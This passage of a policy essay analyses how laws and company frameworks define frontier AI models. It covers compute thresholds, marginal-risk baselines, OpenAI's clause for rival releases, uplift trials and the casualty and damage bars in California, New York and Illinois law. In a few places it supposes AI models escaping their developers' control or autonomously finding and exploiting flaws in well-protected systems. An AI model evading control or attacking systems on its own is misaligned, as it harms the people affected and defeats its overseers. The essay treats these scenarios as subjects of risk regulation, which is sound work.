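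Toner and Fist also distinguish a "thin" frontier, which contains only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes models slightly behind. Suppose a regulator measures thickness in months and covers every model at most 12 months behind the best, and open models trail the best by 4 months. An open model that matches January's best model appears in May and stays in scope for 8 months, until the following January. If the regulator covers only models within 3 months of the best, the open model is never in scope. A thicker frontier therefore covers open models if it is thicker than their lag, but each model eventually falls outside the definition while people continue to use it.

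Toner and Fist nevertheless considered the moving definition the most feasible, because nobody knew how the most advanced models would develop and they wanted rules that helped the government follow that development. They suggested a register to which developers would report a model's training, test results and safeguards. Dropping older models from such a register makes sense because the government has already learned about them, but exempting them from a duty to prevent misuse makes less sense, since understanding a model does not make it safer.

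*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, discusses defining frontier models as those whose capabilities are still unfamiliar. A model would leave the category once regulators were familiar with what it could do. The paper compares this with American chemicals law, which requires permission to make a new substance and treats a substance as new if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Familiar chemicals can still be dangerous, so that approach needs other rules for substances already on the list, and a moving definition of frontier AI needs similar rules for models that leave the category.

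An early version of the California bill used a fixed definition of capability. In May 2024 it covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and any later model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. A cheap model that reached the same level in 2028 would have been covered. The final version replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. As the paper points out, this reversed the effect, from covering capable models that used little computation to excluding models that had become cheap to train.

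The following table applies these definitions to the hospital example, assuming that both models perform at least as well as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024.

| Definition | January's closed model | July's open model with the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| At or beyond the best models of the day | In scope until competitors release better ones | Out of scope |
| Within 12 months of the best models | In scope until the following January | In scope until the following January |
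| As capable as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 | In scope indefinitely | In scope indefinitely |
| Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million | In scope if its training met both conditions | In scope only if its own training met both conditions |

A fixed bar for capability seems best suited to the misuse of a particular ability, such as breaking into hospitals, because the harm depends on what the model can do, not on how it compares with other models. A moving bar suits dangers that nobody has yet identified. A law could use both, with reporting duties for the newest models and safeguards for any model above a set level of dangerous capability. The drawback is that the second group would keep growing, so the law would need a way to exempt models that turn out to be harmless or whose risks other defences have removed.

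The Code allows lighter duties for companies whose models are behind the frontier. Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, the model must be similar to, or safer than, a reference model that either came to market before the Code was published or has passed a full assessment. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the particular risk. The company must also know the reference model in detail, including its architecture and safeguards, and there must be no other known difference that materially raises the risk. The July developer would have trouble using this exception. It would probably know too little about a competitor's closed model, and publishing the weights would remove the protection that the competitor's service had provided.

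### Training computation as a substitute for capability

Regulators need to decide which models to examine before anyone has tested them, so lawmakers have used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a substitute for capability. The EU sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 after the veto of an earlier bill, sets it ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

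Training compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it more easily than a claim about ability. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Toner and Fist add that a high threshold automatically exempts small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

The thresholds reflect different ideas about what the frontier is. When *Legal Considerations* was written, the most capable models had used 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations or fewer. The American threshold was at least twice that, so it covered only models that did not exist yet, while the EU threshold was low enough to cover some existing models.

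The two figures also have different legal effects. A 2023 order by President Biden made 10<sup>26</sup> the sole interim test of whether a general-purpose model was subject to reporting. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model above 10<sup>25</sup> is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider can dispute this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission considers that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it qualifies.

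Compute measures the risk that concerns lawmakers only indirectly. *Legal Considerations* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Any threshold between the two amounts would cover GPT-4.5 and miss its more capable successor. Developers can also improve results by letting a model use more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The Code asks companies to consider this computation when they assess risk, but the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold doesn't count it.

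Thresholds can also change behaviour. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people split larger payments to stay below that limit. A developer might similarly look for ways to count its training runs so that no single model exceeds the threshold. Toner and Fist suggest adding other criteria, such as test results or the number of people who use a model, and updating them regularly.

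Even without any manipulation, a fixed threshold goes out of date. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the government raised it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards. An AI threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. More companies can afford large training runs each year, so the threshold comes to cover models behind the frontier, while better methods allow a capable model to stay below it.

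### The European threshold since 2025

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter were worried about the first of these failures. In a July 2025 statement, they explained that they had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They thought the threshold had perhaps been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

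Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 and called this a notable discrepancy from the chairs' assumption. But their figure is for models, while the chairs' is for providers. Fifteen providers could plausibly have 33 models between them, a little over two each on average, so the figure doesn't show that the rules already covered too many companies. Hundreds of models would be much harder to reconcile with 15 providers.

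The chairs asked the Commission to use several tools. It could raise the threshold, give providers a fast way to dispute the presumption, or explore thresholds based on capability. They also asked it to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Unlike the others, this request concerns risks rather than models, so even a provider well above the threshold would not have to assess a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily.

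The Commission has moved only partway toward the chairs' position. Its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reprinted, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. This is close to what the chairs hold and narrower than the 2024 wording. But the guidelines kept the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, and describing systemic risk this way is weaker than stating a limit on enforcement.

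The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. By April the Commission had not committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to adopt one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

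In June the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, to any model that seems to meet the criteria for systemic risk. In July the EU amended the AI Act for the first time and postponed many duties for other high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. On 20 July, less than two weeks before it could start enforcing those rules with fines, the Commission still gave 10<sup>25</sup> as the current threshold. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, reports discussions about cyber risk, manipulation,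 weapons and loss of control, and mentions no change to the threshold.

The Act lets the Commission amend the figure through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would reduce the number of companies under the rules, bringing it closer to the chairs' assumption. It would also end the presumption for every model between the two figures, including open-weight models that people may use for years. The Commission could still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, but it would have to decide each case separately.

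## Marginal risk: what the model adds

A model can exceed every computation threshold and still add little danger if people could already do the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, the world without the model. If criminals would break into 40 hospitals a year without a new model and 50 with it, the model's marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year and the absolute risk is 50.

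Marginal risk is the risk that a particular release adds, whereas specificity describes a type of risk. In the invented example from the last section, 2 out of 100 novices could finish a dangerous laboratory task with last year's best model and 20 could with this year's, so the risk depends largely on frontier capabilities. If a second company then releases a model that also lets 20 novices finish the task, the risk is still specific to frontier models, but the second model may add almost nothing to it, since novices could already use the first. A release can also add a lot to a risk that isn't specific to frontier models. A company that brings a mediocre chatbot to 50 million new users adds many cases of bad medical advice, although much weaker models give bad advice as well.

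Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood reliably, so it is more practical to test whether people do better with a model than without it. However, the result depends on what the model is compared with, and companies and lawmakers have chosen different baselines.

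### The framework of 2024

An early statement of the idea came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were concerned with open models and proposed six steps for assessing the risk of misuse. For break-ins at hospitals, the steps might look like this:

1. Specify the threat, for example criminals with little training who use an open model to get into a hospital's computers.
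2. Estimate the existing risk without open models, such as how often these criminals already succeed.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates and backups.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, for example a test in which people with the model get into more systems than people without it.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own flaws, if they have staff to repair them.
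6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, against these steps. They concluded that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models relative to older technologies. Some disputes arose because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one researcher could be right that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, while another could be right that suppliers would refuse the attacker's order.

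The finding was that the evidence was poor, which does not show that the risk was low. The approach also allowed two baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises a related policy brief that recommended comparing open models with closed models or with older technology. An open model that matches a poorly protected closed one adds little risk compared with that model, even if both add a great deal compared with a search engine.

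Later work has filled in some of the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) quantifies the second by first estimating every part of a scenario as if no language models existed, using historical rates, past incidents and expert advice, and only then adding the models. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline; a world without capable AI has no AI that could escape. Based on the same difference, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates.

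The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools and models, but finds that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. It adds that comparing a model only on the day of release is not enough, because users can later fine-tune it in ways that weaken its protections. It therefore recommends that developers set triggers for new evaluations.

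The same framework reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This follows from measuring what a release adds to the frontier, but I think it underrates the risk of an open model that only matches the best closed ones, since nobody can withdraw it after release.

### Which world to compare with

Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to whether the baseline includes modern AI. A pre-AI baseline might allow only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

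OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a risk as "net new" only if nobody could currently bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools and resources (for example, those available as of 2021). The comparison includes scale, cost and who is acting. Criminals hacked hospitals long before 2021, but an untrained person could not hack hundreds of them in a weekend, so a model that made this possible would create a net new risk.

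With a baseline of tools from 2021, a risk still counts as net new even if the model that created it is no longer considered frontier AI because much better ones exist. Without that fixed date, if one of today's models lets novices make a pathogen, someone could argue in three years that the risk is no longer net new because novices can do so without frontier AI.

The "net new" test mentions 2021 only as an example, but OpenAI makes that date a fixed part of its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, keeps this baseline. The *Preparedness Framework* uses a different baseline for models that speed up AI research. It compares researchers'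 output with their own in 2024, when they could already use language models.

California's SB 53 includes the comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk. It excludes risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model". For example, an explanation of how a toxin affects the body does not count if a textbook contains much the same explanation.

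The quoted words stop the baseline from rising with each new model. Suppose an open model produces a working protocol for a pathogen that no book or website contains. If the exclusion covered information from any public source, developers of later models could argue that people can already get the protocol from the open one. The law as written rules out that argument, even if the open model is old and weak, because it refers to all foundation models, not only frontier models.

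But the wording leaves a gap. If someone posts the model-written protocol on an ordinary website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, though a court might not accept that reading. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that works out why a particular experiment failed, or carries out an attack itself, does more than repeat information available elsewhere.

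SB 53 has two other exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, however much the model adds to the risk. The other covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If criminals shut down a hospital with ordinary malicious software and used a model only to translate the ransom note, the second exclusion would probably cover the harm.

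The "materially contribute" test is much easier to satisfy than the one in Meta's February 2025 framework. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. An attack that could use either model would still be possible if one of them did not exist. Under a literal reading of Meta's test, neither model is critical, even though the attack would be impossible if neither existed. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

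Google DeepMind's framework has moved in the other direction. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version dropped that sentence but still allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is a sensible use of a post-AI baseline if the other model's weights are public, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a similar one. The European Code of Practice also seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether companies may do so for other safeguards.

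| Test | Baseline | Does it include other AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "net new" test (April 2025) | Existing tools and resources, for example those of 2021 | Not frontier models |
| SB 53's exclusion for information | Similar information that is publicly accessible | Not foundation models |
| Meta's critical threshold (February 2025) | The world without this particular model | Yes, on a literal reading |
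| Google DeepMind's security levels (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | Yes |
| Microsoft's risk assessment (February 2025) | Tools and information currently available | Yes, including open-weight models |
| Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

### Ten small increases

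The choice of baseline makes a large difference over several releases, though it can seem unimportant for a single one. Suppose people attempt ten attacks a year, each of which has a 0.1% chance of success and would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. Expected deaths are 10 × 10,000 × 0.001, or 100 a year. Ten models then come out in succession, and each raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Each release therefore adds 10 × 10,000 × 0.0002, or 20 expected deaths a year.

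| Models released | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.12% | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.20% | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.30% | 300 | 20 | 200 |

A regulator that rejects any model adding more than 50 expected deaths a year would pass all ten models if it compared each with the one before. If it used the fixed baseline instead, it would reject the third, because the first three together add 60.

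Percentages make the later increases look even smaller. The first model raises expected deaths by 20%, while the tenth raises them from 280 to 300, or about 7%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But absolute numbers don't solve the problem of drift, because every release adds the same 20 deaths.

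People would probably not notice the change from experience either. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 1% to about 3%, but even at the higher rate, there is roughly a three in four chance of a decade without one. The expected number of deaths could triple over ten releases, and everyone could still reasonably say that the releases had gone well.

When a new model's risk is measured against that of existing models, absolute risk may rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts AI with established safety-critical industries, most of which judge risks against set criteria and a stable baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope for the same reason. It considers comparison with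 every other available model inappropriate because some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards.

These points favour a fixed baseline, but it can also mislead. In the example, blocking the tenth model would prevent 20 expected deaths a year, not 200, because the first nine models would still be available. A regulator needs the smaller number to know what blocking the tenth model would achieve, and the total of 300 to judge whether the situation is acceptable. If 300 is too many, the best response may have little to do with the tenth model. Better checks on orders of dangerous materials, for example, might halve everyone's chance of success and prevent 150 expected deaths a year.

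*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers say which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This seems better than choosing one baseline for every purpose. The example also keeps the number of attempts constant, which may be optimistic. If easier attacks led more people to try and attempts rose to 15 a year, expected deaths would reach 450.

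### When a rival releases a comparable model

The *Preparedness Framework* has a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a model that has crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and must also meet three conditions:

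- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause has a reasonable purpose. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, such as scientists who study pathogens. If every attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguards add little safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also notes that fixed standards could hold back one company while others proceed with less stringent safeguards. If the first company's customers then move to a less careful one, the standard may not reduce total risk.

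Whether the first condition holds depends on what attackers know and do. In the example above, suppose a rival releases a model that has no safeguards and raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI has an equally capable model with working safeguards. If all ten attackers use the rival's model, expected deaths rise to 300 a year, and removing OpenAI's safeguards would not raise them further.

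Now suppose only five of them use the rival's model and the others know only OpenAI's. The first five then account for 150 expected deaths a year and the others for 50, or 200 in total. If OpenAI removes its safeguards, the other five also reach 0.3% and the total rises to 300. The change adds 100 expected deaths a year, even though a model without safeguards was already available.

Williams and colleagues give reasons to expect something closer to the second case. Attackers may not know which model would help them most, and they may find it hard to switch, particularly from a convenient online service to an open model that they must run themselves. Two models with different strengths may also help an attacker more together than either does alone. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed rules for frontier models.

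The argument fits other kinds of risk even less well. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users harms more people if more people use it, whatever a competitor's chatbot does. For loss of control, suppose each of two unsafe models has an independent 1% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. The clause covers every category that OpenAI tracks most closely, including AI self-improvement, which the company links to human control of AI. The first condition should stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards in such cases, but only if the company applies it strictly.

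The clause also applies when a rival has built a dangerous model but not released it. Attackers can't use that model unless they steal it, so the baseline for misuse has hardly changed. A strict reading of the first condition should again rule out any change.

Confirming what a model can do and how well it is safeguarded is also difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection, but it applied the protection anyway. A company knows much less about a competitor's model, and still less about safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which shows that cooperation can help. Open models are easier to check because anyone can run them.

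The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But if a company with no such rule lowers its safeguards, everyone else's minimum falls as well. Companies that wrongly believe they are stricter than their rivals could also drive the standard down.

The word "overall" doesn't specify a baseline. A rival's release raises the overall risk, and OpenAI could then measure its own change from that higher level. If several companies do this in turn, each adding an amount it considers too small to be meaningful, the result is the same as in the example with ten releases. So OpenAI uses a baseline from before modern AI to decide whether a danger deserves close tracking, but may use a rising one to decide how much protection the danger requires.

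Few other industries reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find occasional parallels in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but that research is strictly supervised. They also compare AI companies with the owners of five asbestos mines that each expose the same worker. If exposure at any two mines is enough to cause the disease, each owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

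The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects the concept as an excuse for building dangerous systems. In a reply to a critic, its author imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If this is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%. Each can therefore claim to add only 3.2 percentage points of risk, although a catastrophe is nearly certain.

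The arithmetic is a strong objection to judging the whole industry by adding up individual marginal risks, but marginal risk is still useful. A company needs the 3.2 points to know what stopping alone would achieve, and the same calculation shows that all three must stop to remove the danger. A company uses marginal risk as an excuse when it cites its own small contribution to argue that the total is acceptable.

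The clause seems defensible in the narrow case where the danger is misuse, the rival's model is open and well known, and tests show that it gives attackers everything OpenAI's model would. Outside that case, I expect the first condition to fail more often than a company under competitive pressure would admit.

The clause may be changed or dropped. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent, though on publishing it OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework to its newest model on 1 September.

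### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

All of these comparisons need evidence of uplift, the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a task with a model's help. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without the model. Random assignment tends to even out differences in skill between the groups, and the tools used by the group without the model serve as the baseline.

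Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of those with models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. In groups of about 76 people, that is four successes compared with five, so one more success in the group with models would have almost closed the gap.

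Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. They are stronger evidence against a very large effect on such tasks than against a moderate one.

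Applying these factors to the 0.1% chance of success in the earlier example would change expected deaths from 100 to 140 a year, with a range from 74 to 262. This is only an illustration, because succeeding at a laboratory task is not the same as succeeding at an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that uplift alone may not overcome practical obstacles, such as getting into a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials. Participants in the trial did not face the first of these obstacles, because the organisers provided the laboratory.

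The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer models would help. Newer models may notice mistakes that the older ones missed, and novices may become better at using them. A single trial also can't establish a trend to project forward. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, although developers have continued to rate the biological risk of their new models by other means.

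The trial also did not measure uplift against OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, because its control group had the internet of 2025. That baseline gets harder to recreate every year because ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers and websites contain model-written text.

The wide interval is also a problem for anyone comparing each model with the one before. In the example with ten releases, the first model multiplied the chance of success by 1.2, and the first eight together multiplied it by 2.6. The interval includes both figures, as well as no effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines a substantial increase as one that is more than detectable. By that standard, a trial of this size might find no substantial increase at any of the ten releases, because each step is too small for it to detect. Repeated trials that give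 the control group the same tools each time would be more likely to find the increase, since the effect would be threefold by the tenth release.

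## What counts as a severe threat to public safety

The second condition of the scoping criterion requires a threat of severe harm to public safety, which is narrower than severe harm in general. Severity matters because a model that makes attacks more likely to succeed is far more important if a successful attack could kill thousands of people than if it would only deface a website.

The phrase "threat to public safety" usually refers to physical harm, or to the failure of services that people depend on, such as electricity, clean water and hospitals. It also suggests that the victims never chose to use the AI model involved. If a model managing an investment fund lost $5 billion through bad trades, the loss would be severe, but few people would call it a threat to public safety, and the fund's investors could have put their money elsewhere. A patient whose ventilator stops because someone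 used a model to attack the hospital's computers had no such choice, and may never have heard of the model. People can't protect themselves from a risk like that by choosing products carefully, which is one reason for governments to act before the harm happens.

The legal tests follow this idea only roughly. California's SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions public safety several times without defining it. The law counts harm to a model's users as well as to bystanders. It also counts loss of property, so a model that stole $2 billion on its own could meet the threshold without hurting anyone. But the law sets no separate threshold for the failure of essential services. If a model shut down card payments across California for two days, shops would lose many sales, but it isn't clear that a lost sale is "damage to, or loss of, property".

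### The bars in figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the highest threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work also covers lesser harms.

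SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident of a kind that the law lists. Deaths and serious injuries apparently count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The definition gives no minimum probability for a "material" risk.

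New York now has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property loss. Without that rule, a 1% fall in the share price of a $200 billion company would be a $2 billion loss and exceed the threshold, even if the company's buildings, data and bank accounts were unaffected. California's legislators added the same exclusion in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing.

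Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* repeats both figures and the single-incident rule but attaches heavier consequences. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The law blog Inside Global Tech summarises this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from any of several listed causes, the last of which covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill set no minimum number for mass casualties.

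No federal statute appears to set such a threshold or override the state ones. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

| Test | People harmed | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
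| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
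| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties | At least $500 million in damage | Not for a series of cyberattacks |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times SB 53's for casualties and 200 times for money. The difference in money is somewhat smaller than that ratio suggests, because OpenAI counts economic damage, which includes losses such as shops' lost sales that may not count as property damage under SB 53.

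Part of the gap makes sense because exceeding each bar has different consequences. OpenAI uses its bar to choose the few areas in which a dangerous capability can delay a release until safeguards are ready. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but does not itself ban any release. A lower bar is easier to defend when it triggers less burdensome duties. By that reasoning, the vetoed bill, *SB 1047*, was the most ambitious of these tests, because it would have prohibited developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its bar for monetary damage was half of SB 53's.

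OpenAI now uses two bars. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer document's paraphrase of California's bar mentions deaths but not injuries. The California committee's synopsis also leaves out injuries, although the full definition appears later in the same analysis. The omission could matter because a chemical attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would meet the casualty bar in all three states. OpenAI's wording doesn't necessarily exclude such an attack, since it gives the 50 deaths only as an example of severe harm.

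These numbers can't be checked against a model directly, since no test can show that a model would kill 51 people. Companies use capability thresholds instead, and SB 53 requires large developers to define them. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. The company had found that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding describes what the model can do, and OpenAI reasoned separately about how an attacker could use such a model to cause thousands of casualties.

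The numbers in the state laws may also be hard to change. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York office that runs the RAISE Act, by contrast, can recommend changes to any part of the law.

### SB 53's three kinds of incident

Meeting one of the numerical bars is not enough under SB 53. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

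- **Helping with weapons.** The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Committing a crime on its own.** Without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Evading control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or its user.

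Under SB 53, a model's help with weapons counts even if a person makes every decision, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find flaws in a hospital's software. They choose the targets and direct each step of the attack, and 60 patients die. The attack involves no listed weapon, the model didn't act on its own, and it did what its users wanted. On a literal reading, the risk of such an attack is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the law.

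This is a strange result, because the law's findings list hacking with AI as an example of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model that carried out attacks on critical infrastructure or gave instructions for them. A court might read SB 53 more broadly. If the criminals only named the hospital and left the rest to the model, the court would have to decide whether naming a target counts as meaningful oversight. As models need less direction, more attacks will probably happen this way, so the gap in coverage may narrow without any change to the law.

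Accidents are another gap. An electricity company might let a frontier model manage part of its network, and the model might misjudge demand on a very cold night, causing a blackout that kills 60 people. Again, this involves no weapon or cyberattack. Murder generally requires more than a mistake, and a model that makes an error while doing its assigned job has not evaded anyone's control. Anderljung and colleagues included accidents in their 2023 definition, and the open-ended last item in SB 1047 might also have covered this case.

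A closed list helps developers because they know which scenarios to prepare for. If it included an open-ended item, they would have to guess which other harms a court might later consider comparable. But the list is narrower than the phrase "weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control" suggests.

The definition is also limited to risks from frontier models. If a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations helped someone release a nerve agent and 60 people died, the risk would fall outside the definition. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new laws may then be necessary.

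### One incident or many

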